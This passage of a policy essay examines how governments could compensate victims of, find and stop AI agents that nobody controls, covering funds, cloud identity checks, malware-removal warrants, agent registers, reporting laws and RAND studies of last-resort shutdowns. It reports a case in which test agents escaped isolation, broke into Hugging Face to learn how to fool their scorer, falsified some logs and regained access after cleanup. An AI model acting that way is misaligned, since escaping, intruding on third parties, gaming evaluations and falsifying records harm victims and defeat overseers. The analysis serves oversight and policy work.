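Insurance could continue for years if the developer had paid in advance. The company in A could also remain the policyholder, with the agent paying the premiums from its income. Legislators would have to bar the insurer from denying victims' claims on the grounds that the agent gave it false information, as many countries do for car insurance. A defect in one model could still ruin an insurer that covered hundreds of agents using it.

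In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers requiring agents without owners to hold assets that they could lose through reckless behaviour, much as capital rules encourage banks to be careful. An agent could spend money in its own wallet before the victims sued, so a bank or court should hold the assets, even though the threat of losing them may then deter the agent less.

In the example, strict liability could still help if the agent's maker were the only party that had disappeared. The company that trained the model might be able to pay the full $10 million, but it would owe nothing if the fault lay in the maker's instructions or in something the agent learned later. A named human is less useful here because few people could pay that much. The maker's former director might also have no power over the agent, and punishing someone who cannot change the outcome does not make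 the system safer.

Of these remedies, only an industry fund can pay victims when nobody knows who made the agent. Britain already has such a fund for victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers finance. A 2024 European Union directive on defective products also lets member states set up compensation schemes for when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists.

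A levy of 0.1 per cent on $20 billion of rented computing power would raise $20 million a year, enough to repay the customers in the example twice. The levy would take 50 years to cover a shared failure that cost $1 billion, so the fund would need to borrow or have a government guarantee for such cases. Careful companies would also have to pay towards losses caused by careless ones.

If country C had a fund like this, the fund could repay the customers and take over their claims against the company in A and the agent's coins. The fund would have no more power in B than C's courts do and might never recover the money, but the customers would not have to wait while it tried.

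## Finding and stopping an AI that no one controls

Even if a compensation fund repaid the customers in country C, the agent that failed them could go on trading. To stop it, an authority would have to notice it, identify it, find its suppliers, cut them off, remove any remaining copies and watch for its return. Governments have some legal power at each step, but it is mostly the power to give orders to a person.

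In the nearest real case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI owned the agents and had full access to its own records, but it still took about a week to identify them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran the tests in isolated environments with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full abilities, according to its August 2026 technical report. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. On 8 July, agents got past the isolation and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login details they found exposed online to break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and downloaded four private collections of code.

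Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The three reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of how it found the agents comes from OpenAI itself.

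Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to files that the agents had stored in somebody else's online account. The files contained Hugging Face login details. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them after the break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after it began.

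OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to a test, which they decided not to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. Staff took the store offline, and the tests resumed two days later.

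The attack had faded before OpenAI knew about it. According to Wijk and colleagues, activity fell sharply on 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified. An agent that pays for its own servers has no scheduled end to its run, so an attack by such agents might not fade in this way.

By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down. Six days later they found another version and shut that down too. If a company can overlook a model on its own machines, a government searching other people's machines should expect to miss some copies.

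Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading statements about safety. If an agent with no owner carried out an attack, the state would have no such defendant to sue.

### Noticing and identifying the system

When nobody owns an agent, the first warning will probably come from a victim or a supplier. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires many important organisations, including cloud companies, to give an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours. The affected organisation must report whether or not anyone controls the attacker. This rule would be less help in finding the example agent, because a failed online service looks like an ordinary business failure.

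How a government responds to an attack depends on whom it blames. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran in 2025. Current and former American officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers after a fictional cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, but wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They could not easily prepare for war with China and ask for its help at the same time.

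The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. The exercises are good evidence of what officials would want to know, but not of whether their chosen measures would work.

OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case by comparing records from both sides of the attack. If an agent had no owner, the victims would still have their own records, but those from the agent's side would be scattered among hosts, payment companies and model suppliers. The agent's own logs might be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the records evaluated. The changes were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, but investigators should still prefer records that a host or bank keeps separately.

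American police can get a warrant for data that an American cloud company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a service provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Both powers apply only in criminal investigations.

### Checking who rents the servers

Investigators can usually trace an internet address to a hosting company, which can then check who rents the machine. This resolved the case of the unclaimed agents on Tencent's cloud. For an ownerless agent, the customer's name might be false, or the host might have only a cryptocurrency wallet address. The host could still check whether the same wallet pays for other servers, which might reveal more copies of the agent.

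Governments could make an AI that no one controls easier to find and stop by requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. In January 2021, the US president ordered the Commerce Department to write such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but had not made it binding when the administration changed a year later. China already requires people to give their real identity for internet access and many online services.

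Identity checks would also affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a dissident who rents a server to run a private messaging service. A legislature could spare most of them by requiring checks only for customers who rent large amounts of computing power, since a messaging service needs far less than a large AI model.

But a threshold would miss agents that rent a small server and buy access to a model from somebody else. In that case, the model's seller would be better placed to run a check, perhaps only on heavy users. Neither check would find a small model running on hijacked household devices, because it has no account with anyone.

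### Cutting off the supply

An American court can order a web host to stop serving a defendant. The judgment against Ooki DAO, for example, extended to any American web host that learned of it. But someone must first sue a defendant the law recognises. An ownerless agent is not a legal person, and a host that rents it a server may have done nothing wrong.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to giving governments a power they can use when an AI system has no owner. If a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, a national authority can tell the companies responsible for it to fix or withdraw it. If they do not act, the authority can restrict the system in its country's market. This could help when a maker has disappeared, though the law assumes that there once was one. The Act would probably not cover the example agent, which lost its customers' money but did not endanger them.

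Shutting down the right machines is difficult even with clear authority. The players in RAND's exercises thought the American government was poorly equipped to shut down selected systems and would need help from the companies that make and run them, including foreign ones. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines. Others raised concerns about civil rights and about security, since a hacker might be able to use the same switch that lets officials turn off a city's delivery robots.

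### Removing copies from private machines

Police have already deleted malicious software from private computers without asking the owners. In the United States, they rely on a 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets a judge issue a single warrant for remote searches of damaged computers in five or more federal court districts. Without that change, investigators might need a separate warrant in every district.

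In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to copy hackers' access tools as evidence and delete them from hundreds of computers running Microsoft's email software. It then tried to notify the owners. It did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious software. In an operation announced in January 2025, the FBI removed the PlugX malware from about 4,200 American computers, using a method that French police and a security company had developed.

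In 2019, French police had gone further, taking over a server that controlled a program called Retadup and using it to make more than 850,000 infected computers delete the program. Most of those computers were in Latin America. Although the server was in France and the infected computers contacted it themselves, the police changed what was running on machines in other countries. That raises the same question about enforcement jurisdiction as logging in to a foreign server. A Rule 41 warrant gives American officers no authority over computers abroad.

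These operations are an imperfect precedent for an escaped AI model, partly because the rule on damaged computers applies to investigations of a hacking offence that a person must commit knowingly or intentionally. At first, the FBI could reasonably suspect that a person had released the model. If it later concluded that nobody had, a judge might doubt whether there was still a crime to investigate. Congress could close this gap by basing the power on danger to the public, which is the basis for health officials' power to remove a hazard from private land.

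In each case, police sent a deletion command that the malicious software or the hackers' tools would carry out, but an escaped model might have no such command. Device makers could then be more useful than the police, because they can send a software update that removes the model. Internet providers could disconnect devices that were not updated.

Deleting files on someone's computer without consent is a serious intrusion, and police with access could look at much more than the malicious program. A warrant can limit them to copying and deleting specified files. Asking thousands of owners for permission would respect their privacy better, but many would never answer, and the model could spread in the meantime.

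Governments could also pay other people to help. Hu and Fangting expect markets to appear in which people compete to recapture ownerless agents and become their owners. A government that offered rewards would have to avoid paying people to recapture agents they had released.

### Watching for its return

A cleaned-up system can be compromised again, as happened at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch. Households are less likely to do this for an infected device such as a doorbell camera.

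An FBI operation against Chinese state hackers, made public in January 2024, had a similar weakness. The bureau deleted malicious software from hundreds of American home and office routers and blocked it from returning, but restarting a router removed the block, and many of the routers were too old to get security updates. Later that year, security researchers reported that the hackers were rebuilding their network.

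An authority could look for copies of a model by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that is the same for every identical file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this method would find only exact copies. It would also be a poor way to find an agent that runs on a published model, because thousands of people may lawfully have the same file.

Opponents could fairly object that such searches would treat every user of an open model as a suspect. The authority could avoid most of this by looking for things unique to the agent, such as its wallet, its stored memory or the addresses it contacts. This would probably also find more of the agent's copies.

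### Registering agents

All these steps would be easier if a public register showed who was responsible for each agent. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and economist, and the economist Andrew Koh have discussed registration and identification as institutions that an economy with many AI agents may need. A company has to register before it can trade as a legal person, and governments could similarly require agents to register before they open accounts or sign contracts.

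Blycha and colleagues propose a version in which a registered agent remains an object in law and the register ties it to at least one identified legal person. Software would check the agent's authority for each action at the moment it acted. The responsible person could withdraw that authority, and organisations would admit only registered agents. An agent that lost its authority would still exist, but organisations would refuse it, as shops refuse a cancelled bank card.

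An agent that lost its registration could keep running and deal with anyone who did not check the register. An escaped model would never have registered. Agents could also register under false owners, since Hu and Fangting's method of hiring people to pass identity checks would work against almost any register. But a register could still reveal which owners had died or gone out of business, if each entry expired unless a person renewed it.

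Registration could be a burden for hobbyists and for developers who publish free software. A legislature could limit the duty to agents that hold money or make contracts with the public, so someone who runs an open model to sort family photographs would not have to register it.

### What developers have to report

The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, points out that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that the United States has no federal plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The laws also differ on whether a developer must be able to stop its model.

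| Law | Status at the end of 2026 | Time allowed for a report | Duty to be able to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force, though the code is voluntary | "Without undue delay" under the Act; five days under the code for a serious security breach | Only for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
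| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | 72 hours | Yes, for models the developer controls |

The EU code is the most specific about escape, because it lists a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems as a serious security breach. The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

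Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that SB 53 also covers loss of control, but the law makes it reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it on that basis. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's tests fit that exception. California could make the law clearer by requiring a report whenever a model accesses outside systems without permission.

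A reporting deadline would not have helped OpenAI find its agents sooner, because it starts only when the developer learns of the incident. Faster reports would mainly help other companies and governments that might face the same agents.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. It would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to check certain customers and be able to shut off their computing. Critics feared that the shutdown requirement would end the publication of powerful models, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's machines. Legislators therefore limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. This protected open models, but it also meant the law would not have covered an escaped copy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting partly that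 it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

A duty to be able to stop a model is still worth having, because it applies before anyone loses control. OpenAI could stop its agents within days of identifying them because they were running on its machines. The duty would be most useful if regulators also required practice shutdowns, which might have revealed the version that OpenAI missed.

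### RAND's studies of the last resorts

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear, agreed threshold for when governments should start an emergency response, and no shared view of which warning signs matter most. They recommend that governments track computing resources and consider requiring companies to report incidents.

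Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it. For the second kind, he recommends investing now in ways to limit what an AI could attack, because nobody could do this afterward.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

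Even then, the AI might survive. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The pulse could do more damage to the power grid, which people would need in order to respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

Governments could also try to shut down the internet. The United States has some influence over the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But if those servers were shut down, stored copies of their records would keep most of the system working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but it would not cut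 every connection, because there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, plus satellites and private networks.

The legal basis for a shutdown is also uncertain. A 1934 US law lets the president close communications facilities during a war or threat of war, but lawyers disagree about how far it covers the internet. The law gives the president no power over facilities in other countries.

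An internet shutdown could stop copies of the AI from coordinating but would not delete them. People would then have to find and remove the copies without the internet, while hospitals, banks and traffic systems struggled to operate. Vermeer also considers sending other AI programs to hunt the rogue one, but he regards this as speculative and warns that people could lose control of those programs too.

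He concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. His study is preliminary, concerns an AI far more dangerous than the example agent, and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Those measures would be much cheaper and more likely to work against any system whose location is known.

### Cooperation between governments

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI. China confirmed the dialogue the next day under a different name. The two governments planned another exchange by November. The channel meets a need that came up in RAND's exercises, where players wanted China's help within days of learning that an AI was responsible. It will work better if both governments decide beforehand which incidents they will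 report and who will answer.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers in a simulated AI crisis.

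Governments could also adapt existing institutions. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. It also suggests that the United Nations' office for digital technology could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. Such procedures would not need a new treaty, but they could not force a country to shut anything down.

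Police can preserve evidence faster, because every member of the Budapest Convention keeps a contact point open day and night for urgent requests. Suspending the example agent would still require somebody in B with the power to order it. B's legislature could let one agency order a dangerous system suspended for a few days when nobody claims it. The hosts and anyone else affected would then get a court hearing soon afterwards.
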